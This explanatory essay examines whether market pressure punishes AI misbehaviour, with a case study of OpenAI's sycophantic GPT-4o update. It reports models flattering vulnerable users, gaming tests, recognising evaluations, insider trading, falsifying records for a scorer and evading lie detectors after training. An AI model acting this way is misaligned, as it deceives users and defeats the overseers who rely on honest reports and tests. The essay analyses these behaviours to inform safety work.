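# When markets punish AI misbehavior, and when they ignore hidden AI risk

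## How markets punish bad products, and which failures escape them

Companies that develop AI systems sell access to them, and a company that sells a faulty product usually loses money. Under this pressure, called market discipline, customers, rivals, investors or insurers make a fault costly, and the firm corrects the product to stop the loss. How well this works depends heavily on the fault. If a chatbot flatters everyone who talks to it, complaints may reach the maker within days. But a model that does something its owner would never have allowed once in ten million uses, and otherwise behaves well, can go a year without a complaint that anyone connects with it. A maker that attends only to its revenue will fix the flattery and may never learn of the rare fault, even if the rare fault does more harm.

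Both are cases of misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. The flattery is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Another common form of misalignment is reward hacking, where a model scores well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might make a failing test pass by rewriting the test.

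Whether the market punishes misalignment depends less on its type than on whether anyone finds it. Visible misbehavior is a failure that ordinary users soon notice and can connect with the product. A latent risk is a possible harm that normal use does not reveal, because it is rare, delayed, concealed or appears only under special conditions. Reward hacking can be either. When a model rewrites a test so that its broken code passes, the programmer spots a clumsy change that afternoon and blames the model, but a neat one lets the broken code go into service. People who disagree about whether unsafe AI will sell disagree largely about how much of the danger is visible.

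### The channels

The most obvious way customers punish a bad product is by cancelling their subscriptions. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) described brand names partly as a means of retaliation, because disappointed buyers buy less of that brand in future.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed how well the threat of losing customers deters cheating in a world without courts. They made the conditions as favorable to the customer as they could. If a firm supplies less than it promised to one buyer, all buyers find out at once, and they never again buy anything from it whose quality they cannot check in advance. Even then, the threat fails if the price only just covers the firm's costs, because the firm gives up no profit when customers leave. For the threat to work, the firm has to earn a margin over whatever costs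 it could recover by closing down, and the present value of those future margins has to exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

A fault that drives no customers away may still force the maker to lower its price, which cuts into the same margin.

Reputation ties the two together. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, treated a good name as a capital asset, which a firm builds up by selling good products cheaply at first and can run down at any time by cutting quality. In his simplest model buyers judge a firm by the quality it sold last time, and the price of a product of quality *q* settles at

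p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

where *c* is the cost of production, *q₀* the lowest quality anyone may sell, and *r* the interest rate over one period. Say a careful version costs $10 to make, a careless one $6, and *r* is 5%. The careful version then has to sell for $10.20. A firm that quietly switches to the careless version pockets $4.20 once and is finished. A firm that stays careful earns 20 cents every period for good, and at 5% that stream is also worth $4.20. The 20 cents is the smallest premium that keeps the firm honest.

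Rivals can speed up this punishment by advertising how their products differ, but only when customers can check the difference. Nelson pointed out in *Advertising as Information* that advertising gives direct information about a brand's qualities when buyers can inspect those qualities before they pay. If a rival claims that its chatbot does not flatter, a skeptical customer can try it for ten minutes, but the customer cannot test a claim that a model won't go wrong even once in ten million uses.

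Investors respond to bad products because they own the firm's reputation. If that reputation is worth the sum of the firm's future margins, bad news can lower its share price, or worsen the terms on which it raises money, before any customer has left. Insurers can charge a careless firm more or refuse its claims. Courts can order a firm to pay damages to those it has injured. Unlike the other channels, this one is open to people who never bought the product.

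### Goods that buyers can judge, and goods they cannot

Nearly all of this depends on somebody finding the fault, and economists classify goods by when that happens. Phillip Nelson began the classification in 1970. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good, whose quality buyers can judge by inspection before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality they learn by consuming it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Some later papers use the term for a slightly different case, in which buyers don't know what quality they need. Repairs are the usual example of a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the customer's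 worry that he has paid for work that was unnecessary or never done, which remains even after the repair is finished and paid for.

A chatbot has search, experience and credence qualities. Its price and speed are search qualities, and its ability to write a usable letter is an experience quality. Its behavior under conditions the user will never set up and the accuracy of a confident medical answer are mostly credence qualities. Flattery falls between experience and credence, because some users notice it within a day while others enjoy it and mistake it for quality.

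Akerlof showed that a market can collapse when only sellers know the quality of their goods. In his used-car example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values his car at its quality, and a buyer would value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, so a buyer who pays *p* gets a car worth, on average, three-quarters of *p* to him. Buyers would lose on average at any price, so no cars are sold.

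The less extreme version of Akerlof's argument also applies to AI. When buyers judge sellers by the average quality of their group, he wrote, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group, so each seller has a reason to offer something worse. In AI, the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system safe is called the alignment tax. If customers cannot tell which developers have made their systems safe, no developer can charge extra for safety.

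The analogy has limits, because AI developers are well-known firms that hope to sell to the same people for years. Akerlof listed brand names, guarantees and licensing among the institutions that counteract the problem. But a brand rewards a firm only for qualities that buyers eventually learn about. Shapiro's model gives a rough measure of how quickly this reward fades as quality gets harder to observe. He considered attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as safety features. If buyers have only some chance of observing the true quality in each period, the interest rate in the formula has to be divided by that chance. With the same $10 and $6 products, a one-in-ten chance raises the price that keeps the firm honest from $10.20 to $12, and a one-in-a-hundred chance raises it to $30. Many people who would pay $10 for the careful version will not pay $30, and if too few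 will, no firm will make it.

### Five properties of a fault

How much of the loss from a faulty product falls on its maker depends on how visible the fault is, how often it occurs, how easily the harm can be traced to the product, how long the harm takes to appear, and whether the person who pays for the product is the person it harms.

Visibility is whether anyone sees the fault when it happens. Developers can miss a fault just as customers can, even though they test their models before release. Some models can recognize that they are in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently there than in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result.

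Frequency matters because a customer who suspects a product is bad becomes sure of it when the fault recurs. A customer who gets one strange answer in a year ignores it. But a fault that each customer rarely sees can still occur often in the world. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them used a system once a week, a fault that occurs once in ten million uses would still occur about 70 times a week, each time in front of somebody who had probably never seen it before and would probably never see it again.

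Attributability is how easily people can trace a harm to a particular product and its maker. Suppose a model writes a subtle security hole into a company's software and thieves find it eighteen months later. The company will blame the thieves, or the programmer who approved the code, and may no longer know which model wrote it. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers know who made what they bought. They noted that when buyers don't know, the lost sales from one firm's shoddy work are spread across every firm in the industry, including the careful ones.

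Markets discipline firms less when buyers take longer to learn a product's quality, even if they always learn it eventually. In Shapiro's model, lengthening that delay from one period to ten raises the price needed to keep the firm honest on the $10 product to about $12.50, because the firm can sell the careless version at the careful version's price until buyers find out. Shapiro treated infrequent purchases, slow detection and forgiving customers as versions of the same problem.

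The last property is who bears the harm. An externality is a harm that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as factory smoke. If a firm's model helps its customers spam strangers, those customers have no reason to complain, and they may like the model more the more it helps them do this. Something similar happens in services that advertisers pay for, where the user is not the customer. Engagement optimization, which means designing or training a product to increase how often and how long people use it, can then raise revenue while making some users worse off. Giving paying customers better information does not help much in these cases, because they have no loss to discover, and firms may even earn more by making the fault worse.

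### When the maker cannot pay

The standard answer to externalities is liability. If a factory has to compensate everyone its smoke injures, that harm becomes a cost of production, like coal. But a firm can only pay what it has, so liability deters it too little when the damages it could cause exceed that amount. Such a firm is called judgment-proof.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the basic analysis. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. An electric utility with $100 million in assets is in the same position when it plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety.

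The size of the second effect depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability a firm pays whenever it causes harm, and extra care only makes paying less likely. Under a negligence rule a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so some firms that could not cover the full harm will still take proper care. This assumes courts know what proper care is, which they may not for a technology this new. As an exception to the general result, judgment-proof firms take too much precaution under certain conditions, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot happen where precaution reduces only the size of the harm and not its probability.

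Insurance only partly solves the problem. The man with $30,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of cover, since seven-tenths of the premium would go toward losses he would never have borne. A government can make him buy it. Shavell showed that compulsory cover leads to proper care if insurers can observe how careful their clients are and set premiums to match. If they cannot, compulsory cover makes things worse, because a fully insured firm whose premium never changes has no financial reason to take care. Insurers can check whether a plant has a safety device much more easily than how well it trains its operators, and an AI developer's testing and training practices look more like the latter. Governments can also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) cautioned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may shut out some parties whose activity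 is worth having. Other remedies in the 1986 paper include direct safety regulation and liability for parties who can control the injurer. Pommey (2026) shows that the division of penalties among those responsible, which standard theory treats as irrelevant, matters when some of them cannot pay.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers who cannot pay from injurers whom nobody identifies, two cases that earlier writers had treated as one. Both expect to pay less than the harm they cause, so both may take less care. An AI developer could be in both positions. It might avoid paying for most harms because they are hard to trace to it, even though it has the money, and be unable to pay in full for a catastrophe that is easy to trace.

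### An illustration with two faults

A hypothetical example shows how the properties combine. A customer uses a model 1,000 times a month. Fault A occurs once in 50 uses, and the customer notices it 90% of the time and traces 90% of the cases he notices to the maker. Fault B occurs once in 10 million uses, and people notice it 10% of the time and trace 10% of the cases they notice to the maker.

| Per customer per month | Fault A | Fault B |
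|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 20 | 0.0001 |
| Share that someone both notices and traces | 81% | 1% |
| Attributed failures | 16.2 | 0.000001 |

There are about 16 attributed cases of A per customer each month, and one attributed case of B per million customers. Each attributed case of B therefore has to cost the maker 16.2 million times as much as an attributed case of A for the two failures to have the same total cost.

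Much of that ratio is reasonable. B happens 200,000 times less often than A, so it should have to be 200,000 times as bad to get the same attention. The remaining factor of 81 comes entirely from differences in how often people notice and trace the two faults. If B is 200,000 times as bad, the two faults do the same total harm. If the maker's loss from each attributed case is also proportional to the harm, B costs the maker 1/81 as much as A.

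Suppose each traced case of A costs the maker ten cents in cancellations and discounts, or $1.62 per customer per month. For B to cost the maker as much, each traced case would have to cost $1.62 million. If that cost comes five years later and the maker discounts the future at 10% a year, the figure rises to about $2.6 million.

Bankruptcy limits how much a company can lose, so a fault that is rarely traced to the company may never cost it as much as another fault does, however much damage it causes. Suppose a start-up has 10,000 customers and is worth a million dollars, including its future business. Fault A costs it $16,200 a month. Fault B happens about once a month somewhere among its customers, but someone traces a case to the start-up only about once every eight years. The most the start-up can lose when that happens is its million dollars, which averages about $10,000 a month, less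 than fault A costs. The same limit applies to large firms. A company worth $50 billion that faces a possible $500 billion disaster has reason to treat it as a $50 billion loss, a tenth of its actual size.

The illustration assumes that the chance of detection stays at 1% however bad B becomes. That is too pessimistic, because people do not overlook nine in ten large disasters. If they noticed and traced every case of B, the 16.2 million would fall to 162,000, which is less than the difference in frequency, and the maker would bear a larger share of the harm from B than from A. Market discipline might then work tolerably well on a rare fault, if the harm is large enough to get people's attention but small enough for the maker to pay for, and if the maker knows about the fault before the first accident.

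## The case that unsafe AI will not sell, and the replies to it

OpenAI released GPT-4, a successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on March 14, 2023. *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), published that month, argued that GPT-4's most remarkable gains over earlier models were in safety. Observers talked mostly about its better reasoning and coding, or about their fear that nobody could control such models. The article presented the six months OpenAI had spent on safety work during development as a competitive advantage.

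A bank will not put a chatbot in front of its customers if the chatbot might insult them or invent an interest rate, so a developer who wants to sell to the bank has to prevent both. Other writers have taken this argument much further, some applying it to AI systems more capable than any person.

### Safety that pays for itself

The alignment tax is sometimes negative. Some supporters of the commercial argument call safety work an "alignment windfall" if it raises a company's profits within about a year. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer tester, found that an early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that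 version to the public. RLHF was also fairly cheap. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that it made up 5 to 20% of the total cost of GPT-3 Instruct, an earlier model.

Some products depend on this overlap between commercial and safety goals. Elicit sells an AI research assistant to people who stake their reputations on its answers, so plausible-sounding answers are not enough. The company therefore splits research tasks into small steps that people can check, which is also a way to supervise AI.

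Other safety work has no such commercial benefit. A developer who wants a model to behave well on unusual inputs may have to accept slightly worse results on ordinary ones. A developer who cares only about ordinary inputs has no commercial reason to check whether a well-behaved model would misbehave when some rare signal appears. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, accept that alignment matters both commercially and for safety, and advise governments and other public-interest bodies to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Public money does little good if it funds work that companies would have done anyway.

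### Alignment as the bottleneck

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more ambitious argument in *Want to win the AGI race?* (March 2023). He addressed people who wanted to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not they cared about safety. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

He thought society would not let a company deploy a system widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected the public to become concerned suddenly, as it had with Covid. In February 2020 he had despaired that society was paying no attention, and a few weeks later Americans were in lockdown. He expected that as AI grew more powerful, journalists, employees, company boards and national security officials would want to know whether it was safe.

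Developers would have no good answer, because their methods depend on people judging what a model does. If a model proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for anyone to follow, people cannot detect bad behavior in it, so they cannot prevent it. Aschenbrenner concluded that a company's ability to align its system could determine whether it got to deploy it, so a company that wanted to win should spend much more on alignment. Even if the problem blocked deployment in only half of possible futures, he argued, solving it would still be enormously valuable.

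Aschenbrenner did ask whether anyone could deploy a future GPT-7 throughout the economy without being able to ensure that it obeyed the law. But he expected most of the pressure to come from people who are not customers. He expected their response to be a "dumpster-fire" and conceded that it might achieve nothing, though he thought an overcautious public would only raise the reward for a convincing solution.

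However, a solution may convince people without making the system safe. Aschenbrenner argues that a company needs a broad consensus that its system is safe. A company in a hurry will look for the easiest way to get that consensus. He also acknowledges in a footnote that companies may keep alignment techniques secret if the techniques become an important competitive advantage. The leading company could then make its own system safe and profit from it while its rivals' systems stayed as dangerous as before.

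### Patching problems as they appear

In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker gave a different reason for optimism. He was criticizing AI 2040, a proposal to hold AI development at a high level of capability, use the AI to research alignment, and only then continue.

Decker compared alignment with aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why airplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine brings one down, regulators require engine inspections, and that kind of crash stops. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs. They do not work out how to keep flying saucers from crashing, because flying saucers do not exist. Decker expects AI developers to find and fix problems one after another in the same way. He wrote that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one," and he sees no basic difference between training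 a model to write working code and training it not to kill people.

If Decker is right, every reason to improve a product is also a reason to align it, so the market hardly needs to reward safety separately. His argument does not involve customers or insurers. He also thought competition could make things worse, because only a company with market power can delay a release to fix a problem. That fits Klein and Leffler's result that a firm needs a profit margin before the threat of losing customers can keep it honest.

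OpenAI has taken a similar but more cautious position. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing each system to learn from its real use how to make the next one safe.

A commenter on Decker's post pointed out that AI 2040 would have researchers slow down once they had quite capable systems and study those, rather than theorize about machines that don't exist. The aviation comparison also has a weakness, because a plane crash is about as visible and traceable as a fault can be, and Decker's own example of a fix is an inspection that somebody made mandatory. Aviation is good evidence that people can patch faults they find, but much weaker evidence about faults that stay hidden.

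### Ordinary tools for an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor relied more directly on markets. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They also expect people to stay in control of it, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They wrote that market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in 2025 that AI safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions."

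Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim that markets alone are enough to ensure safety. American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners all once competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on other people and because customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that companies stop competing this way when regulation makes them bear the costs of the harm. They think safety has helped decide which self-driving car companies succeeded, and they contrast transportation with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media.

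"AI as Normal Technology" argues that catastrophic misalignment is less of a worry because organizations give a machine important work only after it has done well at less important work. Its example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

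### Three claims that need separate evidence

These writers are making at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is not necessarily evidence for the others.

| Claim | Who holds it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Markets fix what users see | *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*; Narayanan and Kapoor, for many accidents | Faults that users notice and dislike, but that last for years without costing the maker sales |
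| Fixing what users see also fixes what they do not | Decker; OpenAI, in a weaker form | Models that stop misbehaving where people check and carry on where they do not |
| Governments and the public will supply the missing pressure | Aschenbrenner; Narayanan and Kapoor, who want regulation to fill the gaps | Serious public warnings, after which companies release models as before or governments require only cosmetic fixes |

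Most critics of the optimistic case accept much of the claim that markets punish visible faults. They expect companies to work hard to avoid another embarrassment like Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations in early 2023. But they doubt that companies will work as hard to prevent deception by AI systems, or failures too rare for customers to notice.

### Buyers pay for what they can check

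A buyer can reward a system only for appearing to do what he wants. Suppose he asks a chatbot for quotations from a scanned document. The chatbot cannot read the scan, but it makes up three quotations that suit his argument. If he doesn't check them, he will be satisfied. If he checks and complains, the developer can train the model to admit when it cannot read a scan, or try to find out why it invents evidence. Either would stop the complaint. The first is much cheaper, but the model may still invent evidence in other situations.

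Optimists reasonably answer that a company using a misaligned AI system is much like one employing a dishonest accountant. Unlike a factory that pollutes the air, it bears much of the damage itself, and companies spend a lot of money to avoid dishonest accountants. If most of the harm from misalignment falls on the companies that use AI, they will demand more than the appearance of alignment.

Fraud can continue as long as the books look right, and a company that catches its AI system falsifying accounts will be under pressure to get it working again quickly. If more training stops the false entries, the company has no immediate reason to ask whether the system has become honest or only harder to catch. Critics compare this to the overuse of antibiotics, in which each prescription treats a patient's infection but contributes to bacterial resistance that later harms everyone.

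Even buyers who want reliability may stop being willing to pay for more of it while more is still needed. Going from 95% to 99% reliability makes a product noticeably better, but eventually the remaining failures become too rare for any one customer to see. If a system has worked *n* times without failing, and future uses resemble past ones, the customer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. So a customer with 1,000 clean uses can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3%. To rule out a failure rate of one in ten million, he would need about 30 million clean uses, so he has no reason to pay a developer extra for that standard.

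The developer has far more data than any customer, but more data helps only if it resembles the situation that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example that bears on their own argument about gradual adoption. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was relying on the doctor's own conclusion. This was an ordinary mistake that involved no deception, and the tool still passed its early tests and went into use.

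### Whether fixing visible faults fixes hidden ones

The most important claim in this dispute is that fixing visible faults also fixes hidden ones. If it is true, companies that care only about complaints will still produce safe models.

There is evidence for this case. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, put a ChatGPT-based trading agent under pressure to make money and let it learn of a merger before the news was public. The agent illegally traded on the information. When the researchers gave it instructions that strongly discouraged this behavior, it stopped almost entirely. Optimists conclude that the agent had been guessing what its bosses wanted and behaved once it was told. They add that the reasoning many models write out has not shown plans to seize power. On this view, training gives a model a broad sense of good behavior, which it applies in situations it was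 not trained for.

The trading result is reassuring about a model that has clear instructions on the exact point at issue. It is weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to mention, and "almost entirely" still allows for the rare failures that customers are least likely to catch. Clear instructions also don't always work. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt included an instruction to report that a task was infeasible.

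Critics of Decker think his method may make hidden faults harder to find. Training rewards a model when it seems to succeed and penalizes it when someone catches it cheating, so the model could learn either not to cheat or just not to get caught. Similarly, a child whose parents punish him for stealing cookies may come to believe that theft is wrong, become afraid of cookies, or start stealing them when nobody is home, and for a while the parents cannot tell which. A commenter on Decker's post argued that when training makes a model behave better, its developers likewise cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see.

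A made-up example shows how retraining a model against a detector affects the evidence. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model, 100 of which tend to deceive, and a detector that catches 90 of those. The developer retrains the 90 until the detector no longer flags them. Sixty become honest, and 30 learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. With the 10 it missed originally, 40 deceptive versions remain. The true rate has fallen from 10% to 4%, while the detected rate has fallen from 9% to zero. The detected rate would also be zero if all 90 had learned to evade the detector, so the developer can no longer measure how much deception remains.

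Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model using a lie detector. In one result, lying fell from 25% to 5%. But when the detector missed too many lies, or training was allowed to change the model too much, the model could learn to evade the detector instead. The fear that training teaches concealment is therefore justified only under some conditions, and a developer has to know which conditions apply.

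One reply is that models are too unreliable to deceive anyone for long, because they will make mistakes when they lie, as they do at everything else. Some programs can be made reliable with little extra computation. If a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly two times in three, and its errors are independent, the chance that a majority of *k* runs is wrong is at most e^(−k/18), so about 125 runs bring it below one in a thousand. As of 2023, neural networks had improved much more slowly. When developers used *k* times as much computation, the error fell roughly in proportion to k^(−α), with α less than 1. If α is one-half, going from one error in three to one in a thousand takes about 110,000 times as much computation. At that rate, models would do many impressive things before they could deceive people without ever making a mistake.

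This gives people time to notice, but the market shortens that time because customers pay for reliability. A model that becomes reliable enough to run a company's accounts may also be reliable enough to falsify them. It might not need to hide its intentions perfectly, either. People work for years beside colleagues they would fire if they could, and mostly hide it. The model could follow a simple rule, such as behaving well unless an unusually good opportunity arises, and its owners might dismiss the occasional odd incident as a bug.

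Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem," though an important one. They note that developers already test powerful models for it, that they can examine a model's internals, and that better AI improves both deception and its detection. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system may behave differently when someone is watching. Ordinary use gives little information about a system that behaves well for that reason, so the measurements that could settle the question have to come from research that customers don't directly pay for.

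Evidence from 2026 has made it harder to claim that alignment happens by default. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems in July falsified records to fool the program that scored them, and at least one of the two models involved had gone through ordinary alignment training. But the agents made little effort to hide from people, and some research suggests that cheating learned on scored tasks does not readily spread to other situations. This is reassuring for people who want honest advice from a chatbot, but it may weaken Decker's argument, because if bad habits can stay confined to one kind of task, good ones may too.

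### Whether anyone else will supply the pressure

Aschenbrenner can accept most of these objections, because he said that people other than customers would demand proof of safety, not that customers would detect deception. Governments or independent evaluators could use much better tests than customers can. His argument fails only if those people do not act, or if they accept poor proof.

Governments may accept weak evidence of safety for the same reasons customers do. Suppose several AI systems commit accounting fraud, RLHF makes the fraud disappear, and governments require every developer to use RLHF. Reported failures go down and officials count the law as a success, but nobody has learned whether the systems are honest. This could happen even if the public is as alarmed as Aschenbrenner expected. An alarmed public may also do very little. Despite decades of measurements and visible damage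 from climate change, large polluters still often get away with token efforts. With AI, there might be much less time between the first undeniable warning and a disaster.

The optimists also disagree about what governments should do. In Aschenbrenner's account, companies invest in alignment because they expect someone to block a release they cannot show to be safe. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argued against government restrictions on AI releases, at least as the main defense, because they thought such restrictions would be costly and easy to get around. They preferred resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by strengthening the computer security of hospitals and power grids. Although they were writing mostly about people who misuse AI, resilience would also limit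 the damage from misaligned systems. But as they point out, it imposes no costs on AI companies, so it gives those companies no new reason to fix their models.

Kapoor and Narayanan called governments' record on resilience underwhelming and blamed, among other things, the veto points that had accumulated in American government over decades. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. This does not refute Aschenbrenner, who expected the response to come late and all at once, but a company planning its budget in 2026 could reasonably have doubted that it would come in time to affect sales.

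If governments do act, the kind of rule matters. Narayanan and Kapoor list liability, labels, standards, audits and inspections among the tools that have worked in other industries. Liability works only when someone can trace a harm to the product. A safety label can help buyers who cannot judge a model, but only if the issuer can judge it. Audits and inspections are the most promising of these tools for hidden misalignment because they can in principle find a fault before it hurts anyone. They also lose the most effectiveness if a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

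## GPT-4o's flattery and its withdrawal in April 2025

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is an easy test of the claim that markets fix problems users can see. Hundreds of millions of people used the product, the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, and users knew OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI reversed the update within days. But it had trained the model partly on users' approval and released it because users in a trial liked it.

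### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality."

Users soon posted screenshots. One had proposed selling literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduced the reply, which called the idea genius, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT suggested investing $30,000 in it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more worrying examples. A user who wrote about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls was told, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted he was a messenger from God.

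Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. Altman conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying," as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

OpenAI admitted in a short post on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a much fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

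Neither post mentions cancelled subscriptions or lost revenue, and few monthly subscriptions would have come up for renewal between Friday and Sunday. OpenAI seems to have acted because of complaints and embarrassment, before it could have known how much revenue the fault would cost it. That still counts as market discipline if the company feared for its reputation, but the episode is poor evidence about how many customers would have left.

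### How users' approval got into the training

To build ChatGPT's models, OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, with reward signals that score answers on things such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. What the model learns depends on how much each signal counts.

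The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the "primary reward signal," which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total score, the candid answer gets 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one gets 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so training favors candor as long as *w* is below 0.375. If *w* starts at 0.34, either of two changes that each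 add 0.02 would be harmless when tested alone. Both together raise *w* to 0.38, and training starts to favor flattery. OpenAI's actual changes were of different kinds and can't simply be added like this, but they could have interacted in a similar way.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are useful for many purposes, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users rate one answer at a time. A user who is told his plan is brilliant may be pleased and click thumbs-up. He learns that the praise is worthless only when he sees the model praise everyone else's plan, and by then his rating is already in the data.

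User approval also had commercial value. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's shift toward training on user feedback had produced a "wow" bump in daily ChatGPT users (reposted in Low, 2025). According to a passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Early versions that relied heavily on this data showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, although people liked the model more.

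### Why OpenAI released it

Before a launch, OpenAI tested each candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of problems in areas such as math, coding and conversation. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. Experienced staff also talked to each model at length, which the company called a "vibe check." Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of users who kept the old one.

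The offline evaluations of the April model generally looked good, and the A/B test results were even better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of the employees said that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure of success at the company.

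Only the vibe check went badly. According to OpenAI, some testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the testers worried more about tone and style. The employees remembered a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. On either account, managers had to choose between a few experts' unease and favorable numbers. They released HH because of what OpenAI later called "positive signals from the users who tried out the model."

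A test for sycophancy might have settled the argument. OpenAI's published rules already prohibited its models from being sycophantic, but the company had no test of whether a new version complied. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so the problem was known and not especially hard to measure. But until April 25, the lack of a test had done OpenAI no harm that it could see.

An A/B test is a small market in which customers try two products and the company counts which one they come back to. In this case, customers favored the faulty one. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let A/B results overrule the testers. A developer that had no such testers, or had stopped listening to them, would have had no internal warning.

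### What the complaints punished

The rollback removed HH but did not end the flattery. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI kept GG, which was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. The company did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August, when it switched to GPT-5, which it had trained to be less flattering.

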